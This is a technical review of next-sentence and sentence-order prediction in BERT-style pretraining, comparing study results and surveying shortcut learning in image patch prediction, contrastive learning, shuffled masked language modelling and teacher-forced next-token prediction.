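The score is the same whichever passage comes first, so the comparison cannot capture order. Topic is also an excellent guide to the right answer if the passages in a batch come from different documents, as they normally do after random sampling. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz suggest that the task helps because it groups texts on similar topics, which makes their vectors easier to tell apart. A related task that brings the vector of one passage closer to the word vectors of its neighbour came second, with an average of 80.0.

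This counts against the view that NSP failed because topic is a useless thing to learn. The training signal may have been too weak, or may have come in an unhelpful form. The Quick Thoughts variant differs from NSP in three ways that could matter:

- No input combines unrelated texts, so MLM always has a continuous passage to work with.
- With 64 candidates, recognising the broad subject is often not enough. Several passages in a batch may be about football, and the model has to find the closest match.
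- The network encodes each passage without seeing the other one. Its vector therefore has to describe the passage's content, whereas the vector that BERT uses for NSP only has to record whether the two segments match.

The topic explanation has problems too. The variant's largest gain over MLM alone was 4.1 points on CoLA, and it isn't obvious why grouping texts by topic would help a model judge the grammar of a single sentence. Logeswaran and Lee also found that drawing the candidates from the same run of text worked as well as drawing them at random. If that holds for BERT, the benefit may come more from having to summarise a passage in one vector than from topic. Training the variant with all the candidates taken from one document would help distinguish these explanations.

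Topic and order seem to complement each other. A model trained on MLM, the Quick Thoughts variant, SOP and TF-IDF prediction averaged 81.7, higher than MLM with any single added task. It kept most of the improvement on CoLA and scored 70.4 on RTE, above SOP alone. After training on 32 billion tokens, the same combination scored 80.1 on the GLUE test sets, compared with 76.1 for MLM alone.

### Later comparisons of NSP and SOP

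In the ALBERT paper, SOP was 0.9 points better than NSP on average. The advantage was larger in Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz's study, but two other comparisons found none:

| Study | Training | MLM alone | With NSP | With SOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz, eight GLUE tests | From scratch | 78.8 | 77.5 | 79.1 |
| Li and Zhao, eight GLUE tests | Continued from BERT | 79.7 | 79.5 | 78.6 |
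| British National Corpus study, four GLUE tests | From scratch | 88.2 | 88.6 | 88.3 |

The studies average different scores, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

Li and Zhao (2021), in *Pre-training Universal Language Representation*, further trained the released BERT-base on each objective. SOP did about as well as MLM alone on inference but lost 3.1 points on MRPC and 2.3 on STS-B, which test whether sentences have the same or similar meanings. BERT had already trained on NSP for a million steps, so this result shows the effect of switching to SOP late, for a single pass through ten million examples. But late training on SOP does not always hurt performance. Iter and colleagues also started from the released BERT, and their SOP model gained 4.7 points on RTE.

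*Trained on 100 million words and still in shape* trained the three models in this comparison from scratch on the British National Corpus. Their GLUE averages differ by at most 0.4 points, with standard deviations of 0.4 to 0.5, so GLUE does not show that any objective is better. SOP scored 1.2 points lower than MLM alone on a test of grammatical knowledge. The paper advises against adding either sentence task.

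They also tested the models on HANS. MLM alone scored 64.4, adding NSP lowered this to 60.5, and adding SOP gave 64.2. We would expect this pattern if NSP encourages a model to match words and SOP does not. Xu and colleagues' large gain on HANS may have come partly from removing NSP, since SOP did no better here than MLM alone. But HANS scores are unstable. The same released BERT scored 69.0 in an earlier published evaluation and 61.8 in this one, a bigger difference than the one between NSP and SOP. The reported variation also seems to cover only repeated fine-tuning, not repeated pretraining.

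*Optimizing Small BERTs Trained for German NER* (Zöllner, Wick and colleagues, 2021) compared the same three objectives on five German datasets, using six-layer models. The downstream task was to find the names of people, places and other entities. This is a poor test of coherence because a model can usually recognise a name from the words around it.

### Do ordering tasks have shortcuts too?

Hiding the topic cue leaves other cues a model can use. "She moved the pot indoors" probably isn't the first sentence of a text, because "she" usually refers to someone already mentioned. A model could learn that a segment beginning with "she" or "however" usually belongs second, without checking who "she" is or what the contrast is.

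That rule works best when the first segment opens a document. Most pretraining inputs start partway through a document, so the true first segment may also begin with "she" or "however". Comparing the two segments gives better clues. Biographies usually introduce a person by full name and use the surname or a pronoun afterwards, and earlier years tend to come first in histories. A rule that puts the full name before the surname, or 1941 before 1945, can often find the right order with little understanding of the events.

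Using this clue is a shortcut if the model only counts pronouns and conjunctions. But these words help make a text coherent, so a model that works out what they refer to or connect is doing what the task's designers wanted.

Iter and colleagues found some evidence that models rely on conjunctions such as "but", "when" and "although" to order sentences. In pairs of Wikipedia sentences that CONPONO ordered correctly and BERT did not, these words were 15% more common than in the training data. They were 11% more common in the pairs that only BERT got right, while random samples of the same size varied by about 1%. Iter and colleagues concluded that both models rely heavily on these words, but "heavily" may be too strong for increases of this size, and sentences with conjunctions could be easier to order for other reasons. The researchers also saw many pairs in which the second sentence referred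 back to a person or event in the first, which suggests that conjunctions were not the only useful clue.

The Shuffle Test, a common test of coherence, raises the same problem for evaluation. A model has to distinguish a document from a copy with its sentences shuffled. In *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the large version of RoBERTa on the test's training examples in less than ten minutes. The model then got 97.8% of *Wall Street Journal* articles right, compared with 93% for the best earlier model. The researchers argued that it had probably learned to recognise signs of shuffling, and that such a high score was unlikely to reflect a good model of coherence. They did not identify those signs, so their explanation is plausible but unproven.

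Their remedy is to test only models that have never been trained on shuffled text. One way is to check whether a language model gives the original document a higher probability than the shuffled copy. GPT-2 medium, a text-generating model from OpenAI, did so for 91.2% of the *Wall Street Journal* articles. The rule would exclude every model trained on SOP or unshuffling, so it also casts doubt on DiscoEval's ordering tests as evidence for CONPONO and for Lee and colleagues' model, which scored 84.1% on one of them after long training on almost the same task.

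Laban and colleagues then made the test harder by shuffling blocks of sentences. A 20-sentence document has 19 joins between sentences. Shuffling single sentences disrupts nearly all of them, while shuffling blocks of five disrupts at most three. GPT-2's average over news, legal texts and Reddit posts fell from 94.5% with single sentences to 77.9% with blocks of five, and on Reddit posts it was close to guessing, at 53.8%. People still got 94% of the news articles right. GPT-2 is old and small, so its score doesn't show what current language models can do, but the drop shows that success with shuffled sentences need not carry over to larger blocks. SOP is closer to the block version, because a swapped pair is two intact blocks with one disrupted join.

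## Did training on next-sentence prediction teach anything useful?

Next-sentence prediction (NSP) taught BERT at least one useful skill, matching texts by subject. In *NSP-BERT*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) used BERT's NSP output to sort news stories into four topics without further training, and 77.5% were sorted correctly. There is less evidence that NSP taught BERT how sentences relate. In an experiment on discourse relations, including NSP in extra training added between zero and two percentage points compared with leaving it out.

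### Relations that no connective marks

Readers often have to infer how two sentences are connected. In "The match was cancelled. The pitch had flooded," the second sentence gives the cause of the first, while in "The match was cancelled. The concert went ahead," it gives a contrast. Researchers call these connections implicit discourse relations because no word such as "because" or "but" marks them. Before BERT, the best systems chose the right relation out of eleven less than half the time.

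Topic matching should help little here. The second sentence always follows the first in the source text, so the two normally share a topic, whatever the relation between them.

In *Next Sentence Prediction helps Implicit Discourse Relation Classification within and across Domains*, Shi and Demberg (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on the Penn Discourse Treebank, a set of *Wall Street Journal* articles with hand-labelled discourse relations. They argued that NSP helps a model predict what comes next, such as a likely cause or consequence. BERT scored 49.3% in cross-validation, 8 points above their earlier system. But BERT also had a different architecture and far more pretraining, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of NSP.

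They also ran a more controlled comparison. Starting from the released BERT, they continued pretraining on unlabelled text from the same field as the test, once with masked language modelling (MLM) alone and once with MLM and NSP. They repeated this with biomedical articles. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Test | No extra pretraining | Extra MLM | Extra MLM and NSP | Effect of NSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
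| Penn, first standard split | 53.13 | 53.39 | 54.82 | +1.43 |
| Penn, second standard split | 53.30 | 51.28 | 53.23 | +1.95 |
| Penn, cross-validation | 49.30 | 49.32 | 49.35 | +0.03 |
| Biomedical, fine-tuned on Penn | 44.79 | 43.99 | 45.19 | +1.20 |
| Biomedical, fine-tuned on biomedical text | 63.02 | 65.02 | 66.04 | +1.02 |

Shi and Demberg found that every difference was statistically significant except the one in cross-validation. That exception matters because cross-validation tests the model on ten different portions of the articles, so its result depends least on which articles are in the test set. On the second split, NSP only offset the harm from the extra MLM training.

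The results for individual relations don't fit the "expectations" argument well either. On the first split, NSP raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) from 0.51 to 0.55 for contrasts and from 0.49 to 0.53 for conjunctions. For causes, where expectations about events should help most, the score fell from 0.61 to 0.60.

Both versions started from a BERT that had already trained on NSP, so the experiment measures the value of further NSP training on new text. This further training may have been harder than the original, since topic is a weaker cue within one financial newspaper than across all of Wikipedia. The gains may therefore overstate what BERT learned from NSP the first time.

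### What DiscoEval found in BERT's vectors

Chen, Chu and Gimpel (2019) introduced DiscoEval in *Evaluation Benchmarks and Learning Criteria for Discourse-Aware Sentence Representations*. It tests a frozen network's sentence vectors, and Iter and colleagues later used it to evaluate CONPONO. BERT-base averaged 57.7% and BERT-large 58.6%, compared with 56.2% for ELMo, an earlier network trained only to predict words. Chen and colleagues attributed BERT's lead to training on neighbouring sentences, but BERT and ELMo differ in many other ways.

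In one test, a model's vectors are used to predict which of two adjacent sentences came first. BERT-base scored 68.5%, against 50% for guessing, so its vectors contain some information about order. That information might not show up in a score like the 52.0% in the ALBERT experiment. But ELMo, which wasn't trained on any sentence task, scored 65.6%, so most of the information probably doesn't come from NSP.

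Some of what the training taught may not concern the relation between sentences. In a similar test, a classifier has to decide where a sentence belongs in a five-sentence passage. Chen and colleagues' baseline network scored 47.3% when the classifier was given all five sentences and 43.2% when it was given only the sentence to be placed, while guessing would score 20%. Most of the success therefore came from recognizing what typical opening and closing sentences look like.

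Of the seven tests, the coherence test is the closest to NSP. The classifier reads six sentences and decides whether one of them comes from another text. For the Wikipedia version, Chen and colleagues took the intruding sentence from an article in similar categories, to make it harder to spot. This was the only test on which BERT-base did worse than ELMo (58.9% against 60.7%), though it should have been one of BERT's best results if NSP had taught the model to recognise a continuation.

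The test puts BERT at a disadvantage because in the test it encodes each sentence separately, whereas in NSP it reads both segments together. When Iter and colleagues gave their networks the sentences in pairs, a BERT with extra training on sentence-order prediction (SOP) scored 88.8% on the Wikipedia version, compared with 65.1% for BERT-large with separate sentences. They copied the original BERT's scores from the earlier paper instead of testing it on pairs, so the gain could come from SOP, the new input format or what NSP had already taught the network.

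A high score on this test would not rule out topic matching. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the intruder sentence is about an artist's studio in New York, while the rest of the passage is about a Roman siege. A human annotator spotted 98% of the Wikipedia cases.

RoBERTa, which has no NSP, averaged only 51.4% on DiscoEval in Iter and colleagues' tests. This is weaker evidence for NSP than it appears, because they extracted the vectors differently from how Chen and colleagues had for BERT. For several tests, Iter and colleagues used only the network's summary vector, which RoBERTa's pretraining never trains directly.

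### Turning labels into neighbouring sentences

Sun and colleagues used the NSP classifier itself. To classify "The Italian team won the European Cup", their method works as follows:

1. Write each possible label as a short sentence, such as "This is sports news" or "This is finance news".
2. Give BERT the original text and one of these label sentences as the two segments of an NSP pair.
3. Record the probability that the second segment follows the first.
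4. Repeat this for every label and choose the one with the highest probability.

If *x* is the text and *p<sub>j</sub>* is the sentence for label *j*, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_j \; P(\text{is next} \mid x, p_j)$$

The order of the segments can vary. In the English experiments, the label sentence came first and the text second.

Sun and colleagues compared this with PET (pattern-exploiting training), which hides the label word in a sentence like "This is ____ news" and has the model fill it in using MLM. Both methods used the same BERT-large. These are the accuracies, in percent, without any labelled training examples:

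| Test | Always choosing the commonest label | PET | NSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews (topic of a news story) | 25.0 | 54.5 | 77.5 |
| Yahoo! (topic of a question) | 10.0 | 25.6 | 47.0 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of a film review) | 50.9 | 67.6 | 75.6 |
| MR (sentiment of a film review) | 50.0 | 65.3 | 74.4 |
| CR (sentiment of a product review) | 50.0 | 61.2 | 59.4 |
| MPQA (positive or negative opinion) | 50.0 | 63.9 | 59.9 |
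| Subj (subjective or objective sentence) | 50.0 | 61.0 | 53.9 |

These results are roughly what we would expect from a model that had learned to match topics. NSP's largest leads, of more than 20 points, are on the two topic tests. On Subj, where both kinds of sentence are about films, it does little better than guessing. The film-review results need a slightly broader explanation than topic matching, since every label sentence is about the same subject. BERT may have learned that "terrible" tends to occur near other negative words, which is still word association and doesn't require following an argument.

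With 16 labelled examples per class, NSP averaged 82.0% over the seven tests, PET 81.8% and ordinary fine-tuning 74.9%. Another method, EFL, judges whether the text implies each label sentence. It averaged 82.1% when first trained on MNLI, which has about 393,000 hand-labelled pairs, and 76.6% without that training. NSP's automatically generated labels were therefore about as useful here as a large hand-labelled dataset.

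When Sun and colleagues replaced the pretrained classifier with an untrained one, accuracy fell by 3 to 11 points on the four sentiment and opinion tests. But PET, which used the MLM output of the same network, did almost as well as the pretrained classifier, so a developer with a few labelled examples would have lost little accuracy without NSP.

The method had difficulty with tests in which each example is already a pair of sentences. BERT gave most of these pairs a probability close to 1 of being consecutive, whatever the correct label. This fits the ALBERT result, where the network seems to have classified most pairs as consecutive in either order. Sun and colleagues therefore ranked the pairs by probability and used a small labelled set to choose where to divide the ranking.

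The ranking scored 67.6% on QNLI, 55.6% on RTE and 39.4% on MNLI, compared with 49.5%, 52.7% and 32.7% for always choosing the most common label. Small differences between probabilities near 1 can therefore carry information that the usual cutoff of 0.5 discards. QNLI's wrong sentences come from the same paragraph as the right ones, so QNLI also directly tests BERT's NSP output on hard pairs. BERT did better than chance on them, but far worse than the 97–98% it reached on ordinary NSP pairs.

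### Why did QNLI benefit most?

QNLI was also the test on which BERT's score fell most when Devlin and colleagues removed NSP. This may be because NSP taught the model to match topics closely enough to tell apart sentences within one paragraph, but neither Devlin and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues tested this explanation.

Suppose that the question is "Who designed the lighthouse?" and the paragraph contains these two sentences:

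- "An engineer from Cork designed the tower in 1871."
- "Its lamp burned whale oil until 1902."

Both are about the lighthouse, so a broad topic check wouldn't distinguish them. But only the first is about its design, so a model that matches shared or related words would choose correctly without working out that "an engineer from Cork" answers "who". NSP may teach a finer topic check, based on rare names or unusual verbs that both segments share.

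The same skill would be much less useful on MNLI and RTE, where the two sentences are usually about the same thing whether or not the second follows from the first. For example, "The ferry left at nine" and "The ferry never left" share a topic but contradict each other. This would explain why the NSP output ranked QNLI pairs so much better than MNLI or RTE pairs, and why removing NSP lowered BERT's score much more on QNLI than on MNLI.

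Training the vector *C* directly through NSP may also have helped, but the MNLI and SST-2 classifiers use the same vector and gained very little. One could test the matching explanation by collecting QNLI questions for which a wrong sentence shares more words with the question than the right one does. If BERT's advantage from NSP comes from matching, it should shrink or disappear on these questions.

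### Reversing the meaning of the next sentence

Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, kept the form of NSP but made each false next sentence by reversing the meaning of the true one. After "The computer screen stayed blank", the true next sentence is "It didn't display any images" and the false one is "It displayed some images". Their program adds or removes "not", "n't" or "never" and adjusts the grammar. It got 96 of 100 checked sentences right.

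These negative examples remove the topic cue almost completely, since both versions of the second sentence are about the same thing and share most of their words. The word "not" doesn't give the answer away either, because half of the true continuations contain a negation and half don't. (Rezaei and Blanco write that BERT's original false sentences came from the same article, but Devlin and colleagues drew them from the whole corpus.)

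A model could still use other shortcuts, because the edited sentence may sound slightly unnatural or be false. A model that has learned some geography could reject "Paris is not the capital of France" without using the sentence before it. Training a classifier on the second sentences alone would show how much these clues help.

Rezaei and Blanco also introduced a polarity task, in which the model reads only the first sentence and predicts whether the next one will contain a negation. They gave BERT and RoBERTa extra training on one or both tasks and then fine-tuned them on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages that contain negations. These are the accuracies in percent:

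| Model | No extra training | Polarity task | Modified NSP | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.4 | 47.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| BERT-large | 48.5 | 51.8 | 51.9 | 50.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 48.2 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 56.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 64.9 | 67.3 | 68.0 | 68.3 |

All of these gains are statistically significant. CondaQA also includes edited versions of each passage, and some of the edits change the correct answer. With modified NSP, RoBERTa-base answered 17.6% of questions correctly for every version, up from 2.4%, while BERT-base improved only from 3.4% to 3.6%.

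Results elsewhere were mixed. On a version of RTE with added negations, modified NSP raised BERT-base from 52.7% to 74.5%. On similar versions of SNLI (another inference test) and MNLI, RoBERTa-base lost 0.6 points. Training on both tasks together could also damage a model's factual knowledge. RoBERTa-large's accuracy on one set of fill-in-the-blank facts fell from 15.5% to 3.7%.

Topic can't explain success on the modified task, so the CondaQA gains show that judging continuations can teach a model something useful when the false ones are on the same topic as the true ones. The gains don't show, however, that the original NSP taught BERT anything useful. RoBERTa-base, which had never trained on NSP, improved the most.

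It is also unclear how much of the gain required the models to relate the two sentences. The comparison models had no extra training, and Rezaei and Blanco did not train a version on ordinary NSP with the same text. In another experiment, their program only added negations or only removed them. If each false sentence still appeared alongside its original, a model could have solved the task just by checking the second sentence for a word like "not". This training still improved every model except BERT-large, though by less than training that used both added and removed negations. Some of the benefit may therefore come from learning to pay attention to negation words.

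## Do other pretraining objectives have shortcuts too?

Yes. Researchers have found shortcuts in training objectives for images, in masked language modelling (MLM) and in next-token prediction, where a model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. The cue is different in each case:

| Objective | Intended skill | Cue that can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Placing image patches | Recognising objects and their parts | Colour fringes from the camera lens |
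| Matching altered copies of an image | Representing everything that distinguishes one image from another | One easy feature, such as colour |
| MLM | Grammar and meaning | Which words tend to occur together |
| Next-token prediction | Planning an answer | The earlier steps of the correct answer |

### Colour fringes in photographs

In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) trained a network to predict where one patch of a photograph lay relative to a neighbouring patch. There were eight possible positions, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Anyone who recognises a cat can place its ear relative to its neck, so they expected the task to teach the network about objects and their parts.

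Three years before BERT, they also discussed a task that closely resembles next-sentence prediction (NSP), in which a network would distinguish real photographs from ones with a patch pasted in from another image. They dismissed it as trivial because the network could identify the foreign patch by its colour and lighting. Cutting both patches from one photograph removes that cue, much as taking both segments from one document removes most of the topic cue.

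They also left a gap of 48 pixels between patches 96 pixels wide and shifted each patch at random by up to 7 pixels, so that the network couldn't simply match lines or textures running from one patch to the next.

The network still learned a shortcut. Camera lenses focus different colours slightly differently, and in some cameras this shrinks the green part of the picture towards the centre. Edges then have thin green and magenta fringes that vary across the frame. A network that detects these fringes can locate each patch in the frame, and so work out the patches' relative position, without recognising what they show.

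Doersch and colleagues noticed the problem when they looked for patches that the network represented similarly. Some matching patches showed unrelated things but came from the same part of the image. To confirm the cause, they trained a network to predict a patch's absolute position. On the 10% of images where it was most accurate, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre.

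One of their repairs removes the green–magenta component from every pixel. If *c* holds a pixel's red, green and blue values and *a* = (−1, 2, −1), the new colour is

$$c' = c - \frac{c\cdot a}{a\cdot a}\,a$$

One repair removes the green–magenta component of the colour, so pure green (0, 1, 0) becomes the grey (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and pure magenta (1, 0, 1) becomes a lighter grey. This raised the error in the position test to 0.321, which cancels a little over half of the network's advantage over guessing the centre. The other repair randomly drops two of the three colour channels from each patch and fills them with noise.

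Pretraining helped with either repair. On a standard object-detection test, the network scored 39.8 without pretraining, 45.7 after pretraining with the first repair and 46.3 with the second. A network pretrained on hand-labelled images scored 54.2. Doersch and colleagues give no detection score for pretraining without a repair, so we don't know how much the colour fringes hurt performance.

The repaired task was still hard. The network placed 38.4% of patches correctly, about as well as people do, whereas BERT reached 97–98% on NSP. Some of the remaining errors are probably unavoidable, because two patches of plain sky contain no clue to how they fit together.

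*Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) describes a gentler fix, which separates each image into brightness and colour and blurs only the colour. This hides the colour fringes but keeps the detail in brightness and some of the colour patterns.

### Removing image shortcuts automatically

These repairs all depended on someone noticing the shortcut. Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, looked for a method that doesn't. They trained a second network, which they called a lens, to make small changes to each image that would make the training task harder. Its loss is

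$$L_{\text{lens}} = -L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i \lVert x_i - \text{lens}(x_i)\rVert^2$$

The first term falls when the main network does worse on its task, and the second grows with the size of the changes. The method assumes that the features a network exploits first are also the easiest for an adversary to remove.

They tested this assumption by adding a shortcut. The main network had to predict how far the researchers had rotated small photographs, and they drew an arrow in a corner that gave the answer away. They then froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its representations to sort the photographs into ten classes. The classifier scored 81.8% when the network had trained on clean images, but only 17.8% when it had trained on images with the arrow. With the lens added to remove the shortcut, the classifier scored 76.8%, so removing a shortcut can restore most of the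 representation's lost quality.

The gains on real photographs were much smaller. Across four training tasks, the lens raised accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, by 1.8 to 3.7 percentage points. These experiments already used the standard hand-designed repairs, which left less to fix. The lens's changes also showed what each task depended on. For placing patches, it mainly altered colour fringes at sharp edges, as Doersch and colleagues' explanation predicts. For rotation, it hid text and watermarks, but also the eyes and noses of dogs.

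Minderer and colleagues concluded that one can't tell from the training task alone whether a shortcut feature is useless. For example, a dog's eyes make it easy to tell which way up a picture is, but they also help to identify the dog. Minderer's team therefore combined the representations of the altered and unaltered images before testing them. Likewise, topic is a shortcut for judging continuations in NSP, but it is useful for sorting news stories.

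### Shortcuts in contrastive learning

In contrastive learning on images, a network has to match two randomly altered copies of a picture among copies of other pictures. The task resembles Quick Thoughts, with pictures in place of sentences. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved that the loss does not determine which features the network learns. Under simplifying assumptions, including independent features and an unlimited supply of other pictures, a network can reach the lowest possible loss whether it represents a given feature or ignores it.

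They then trained 33 networks with different settings on artificial images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Networks with a lower loss made fewer errors in recognising colour but more in recognising shape and texture. Doing better on the pretraining task can therefore make a representation worse for some uses.

When the wrong candidates were harder to rule out, the pattern reversed, with the networks representing shape and texture better and colour worse. Robinson and colleagues explain this with a second proof, which shows that if the right and wrong candidates all share a feature, that feature cannot help tell them apart, so a network that minimises the loss discards it.

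This suggests that removing topic as a cue has a drawback. Sentence-order prediction (SOP) gives a network no reason to represent topic, though MLM can when a model trains on both. This limitation of SOP may also be why Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz got their best results by combining it with tasks that depend on topic.

Robinson and colleagues' remedy changes the similarity scores instead of the images. Let *v* be the network's vector for a picture, *v*⁺ the vector for its match and *v<sub>i</sub>*⁻ the vectors for the other pictures. The modified loss is

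$$\ell_\varepsilon = -\log\frac{e^{(v\cdot v^+ - \varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(v\cdot v^+ - \varepsilon)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{(v\cdot v_i^- + \varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

where *τ* controls how strongly the loss concentrates on close competitors. Setting *ε* to zero gives the ordinary loss. A positive *ε* makes the true match look less similar and the others more similar, so the network needs additional features to separate them. Training on the average of the two losses improved the representation of colour, shape and texture together. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, however, accuracy rose only from 80.4% to between 80.7% and 81.1%.

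### Masked language modelling on shuffled text

MLM is meant to teach a model language, including its grammar. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) tested how much of MLM's success depends on word order. They trained RoBERTa-base on books and Wikipedia after shuffling the words within every sentence so that no word kept its place, and fine-tuned it on downstream tasks in normal English. For comparison, they trained one model on normal text and another on words drawn at random according to their frequency in the corpus.

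The upper part of the table shows accuracy after fine-tuning. In PAWS, the model judges whether two sentences with nearly the same words are paraphrases, so its designers expected models to need word order to solve it. The last two rows show results on grammar tests without fine-tuning, where the model has to assign a higher probability to the correct form of a hidden word than to an incorrect one. Guessing would score 50% on both tests.

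| Test | Normal text | Shuffled sentences | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 91.3 | 91.0 | 85.6 |
| QNLI | 92.5 | 89.1 | 66.9 |
| MNLI | 86.1 | 82.6 | 71.9 |
| SST-2 | 93.8 | 90.4 | 83.2 |
| MRPC | 89.1 | 86.1 | 70.6 |
| RTE | 73.6 | 68.5 | 53.7 |
| PAWS | 94.5 | 89.7 | 58.6 |
| Verb agreement | 91.2 | 59.0 | 65.4 |
| Pairs of correct and incorrect sentences | 88.1 | 70.7 | 50.1 |

Shuffling lowered scores by only 3.3 points on average on the fine-tuned tasks, but by 32 points on verb agreement. In "The letters in the drawer ____ old", for example, a model has to choose "are" although the nearest noun is singular. Shuffling made almost no difference on a third grammar test, which used nonsense sentences, but scores on that test varied widely between training runs.

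Sinha and colleagues concluded that MLM's downstream success comes largely from learning which words occur together. Their conclusion is about what is enough to do well on the downstream tests. The grammar scores show that a model trained on normal text still uses word order.

Models can also learn what they need to know about word order from the labelled examples used in fine-tuning. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning text as well, scores fell noticeably on every task except QQP and QNLI, where they fell only slightly. Those two tasks therefore hardly need word order.

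### Order information that survives shuffling

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, replied that the shuffled text still contained traces of order. They identified three sources:

- Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens. If the tokenizer splits "lighthouse" into "light" and "house", the two pieces stay together and in order, which teaches the model that adjacent positions are related.
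- Shuffling a short sentence often leaves some of the original neighbours side by side.
- Short and long sentences tend to contain different words, which gives the model a weak clue about position even if the program shuffles the tokens themselves.

They trained a simple classifier on the models' word vectors to predict which of two words comes first in a normal sentence. With 2,000 training examples, it was right 81.5% of the time for the normal model, 66.0% for the shuffled one, and 50.4% for a model without position information, which is no better than chance. The shuffled model therefore represents position to some extent, which is a weaker ability than representing how order affects meaning.

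Shuffling lowered scores more on harder downstream tests. The drop was less than 2 points on COPA, but 12.4 on ReCoRD, a reading test, and 7.2 on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. ReCoRD and WinoGrande were filtered to remove examples that simple cues could solve. On another pronoun test, the score fell from 73.5% to 62.9%, no better than that of a model without any position information. One of its sentences is "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." A reader has to know who did the explaining to work out who "he" is, and an unordered list of the words does not contain that information.

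The two papers agree that a model trained with MLM can learn much of what it needs for GLUE from word associations alone, but that it needs more for tasks that depend on who did what to whom. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, likewise describes word order as unnecessary in many examples, but necessary in cases such as telling "the dog saw the cat" from "the cat saw the dog".

### Next-token prediction and the first step of a plan

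During training, a next-token model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, even where its own predictions would have been wrong. Researchers call this teacher forcing. When people use the model, it continues from its own output instead.

A common criticism of next-token prediction is that mistakes accumulate as the model generates text. If a model has a 1% chance of error on each token, about 87% of its 200-token answers contain at least one error. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) pointed out that this argument assumes training has produced an accurate next-token predictor. They showed that teacher forcing can prevent training from producing one.

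Their task uses a graph in which several arms lead out from a central node. The model has to write out the arm that ends at a given goal. Suppose that the start is 7, the goal is 18 and the arms are:

- 7 → 12 → 30 → 4
- 7 → 25 → 9 → 18
- 7 → 3 → 41 → 16

The prompt lists the nine connections in random order, followed by the start and the goal. The correct answer is 7, 25, 9, 18. A simple way to find it is to work backwards, since only 9 leads to 18 and only 25 leads to 9. But teacher forcing makes most of the answer easier still:

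| Token to predict | Correct tokens supplied | Easiest method |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7 | Work backwards from 18, or guess among 12, 25 and 3 |
| 9 | 7, 25 | Look up the connection that starts at 25 |
| 18 | 7, 25, 9 | Look up the connection that starts at 9 |

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the look-up rule the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to involuntary cues from its trainer. A model that looks up the later nodes and guesses the first one predicts 78% of these three tokens correctly during training but finds the right path only a third of the time.

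The model can still reduce its loss by learning the first step, because guessing among three arms leaves a loss of ln 3, or 1.10 nats, on that token. The later tokens could have provided a training signal for the route one node at a time, but the look-up rule has already reduced their loss to almost zero, so they no longer help. The model now has to learn the whole backward search from the first token alone, and getting any part of the search wrong makes the prediction useless. With 10 candidate operations for each of five steps, there would be 100,000 combinations to try. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove a bound of this form under assumptions about how the model learns.

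Their experiments fit the argument. They trained three models on 200,000 graphs: a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. Within each experiment, the graphs all had the same shape and differed only in the node numbers and the order of the list. The models learned the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs they did no better than choosing an arm at random, which gives about 20% accuracy with five arms. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. The exception was graphs with many arms, which were hard to train on.

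### Remedies for the planning failure

Reversing the answer solves this particular task. If the model has to write 18, 9, 25, 7, every step is a look-up that requires no planning. Even models trained from scratch learned the task in this form. The reversal works because the researchers already knew which direction was easy.

A more general remedy is to stop supplying the correct earlier tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced them with a meaningless placeholder, so the model had to predict the entire path from the prompt alone. In most cases the model couldn't learn even the training examples, but on some of the easier graphs it solved new examples too, and it learned the nodes nearest the goal first. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), a follow-up study, notes that the method worked inconsistently but counts the successes as further evidence that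 teacher forcing causes the failure.

Writing out the intermediate steps could also help. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite theoretical work in which next-token prediction learns otherwise unlearnable tasks when the training text includes the reasoning before the answer. Here, that would mean writing the backward path before the forward one. Their training data had no such text before the crucial first token.

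*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) adopts the same diagnosis and connects it to errors the model makes after training. A model that never learned the first step will often get it wrong, and its later predictions then build on the mistake. In the example, a model that starts with 12 will go on to predict 30 and 4 with high confidence.

One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that next-token prediction can teach any task a model could represent, but it doesn't show how often ordinary text poses the same problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the problem arises in stories whose ending depends on an event the writer had to plan, but they acknowledge that this is hard to test. Their models were small by current standards, and each was trained on only one shape of graph.

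### How NSP differs from predicting every token

NSP asks for one yes-or-no answer per pair, and a single cue can supply most of it. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *S* the shallow cues and *C* everything else in the context. The most that a model can still gain by using *C* is the conditional mutual information

$$I(Y;C\mid S) = H(Y\mid S) - H(Y\mid S,C)$$

where *H* is the lowest average loss possible with the given information. For NSP, this gain cannot exceed the loss that a topic check leaves behind, which was 0.14 bits per pair in the illustrative 98% example.

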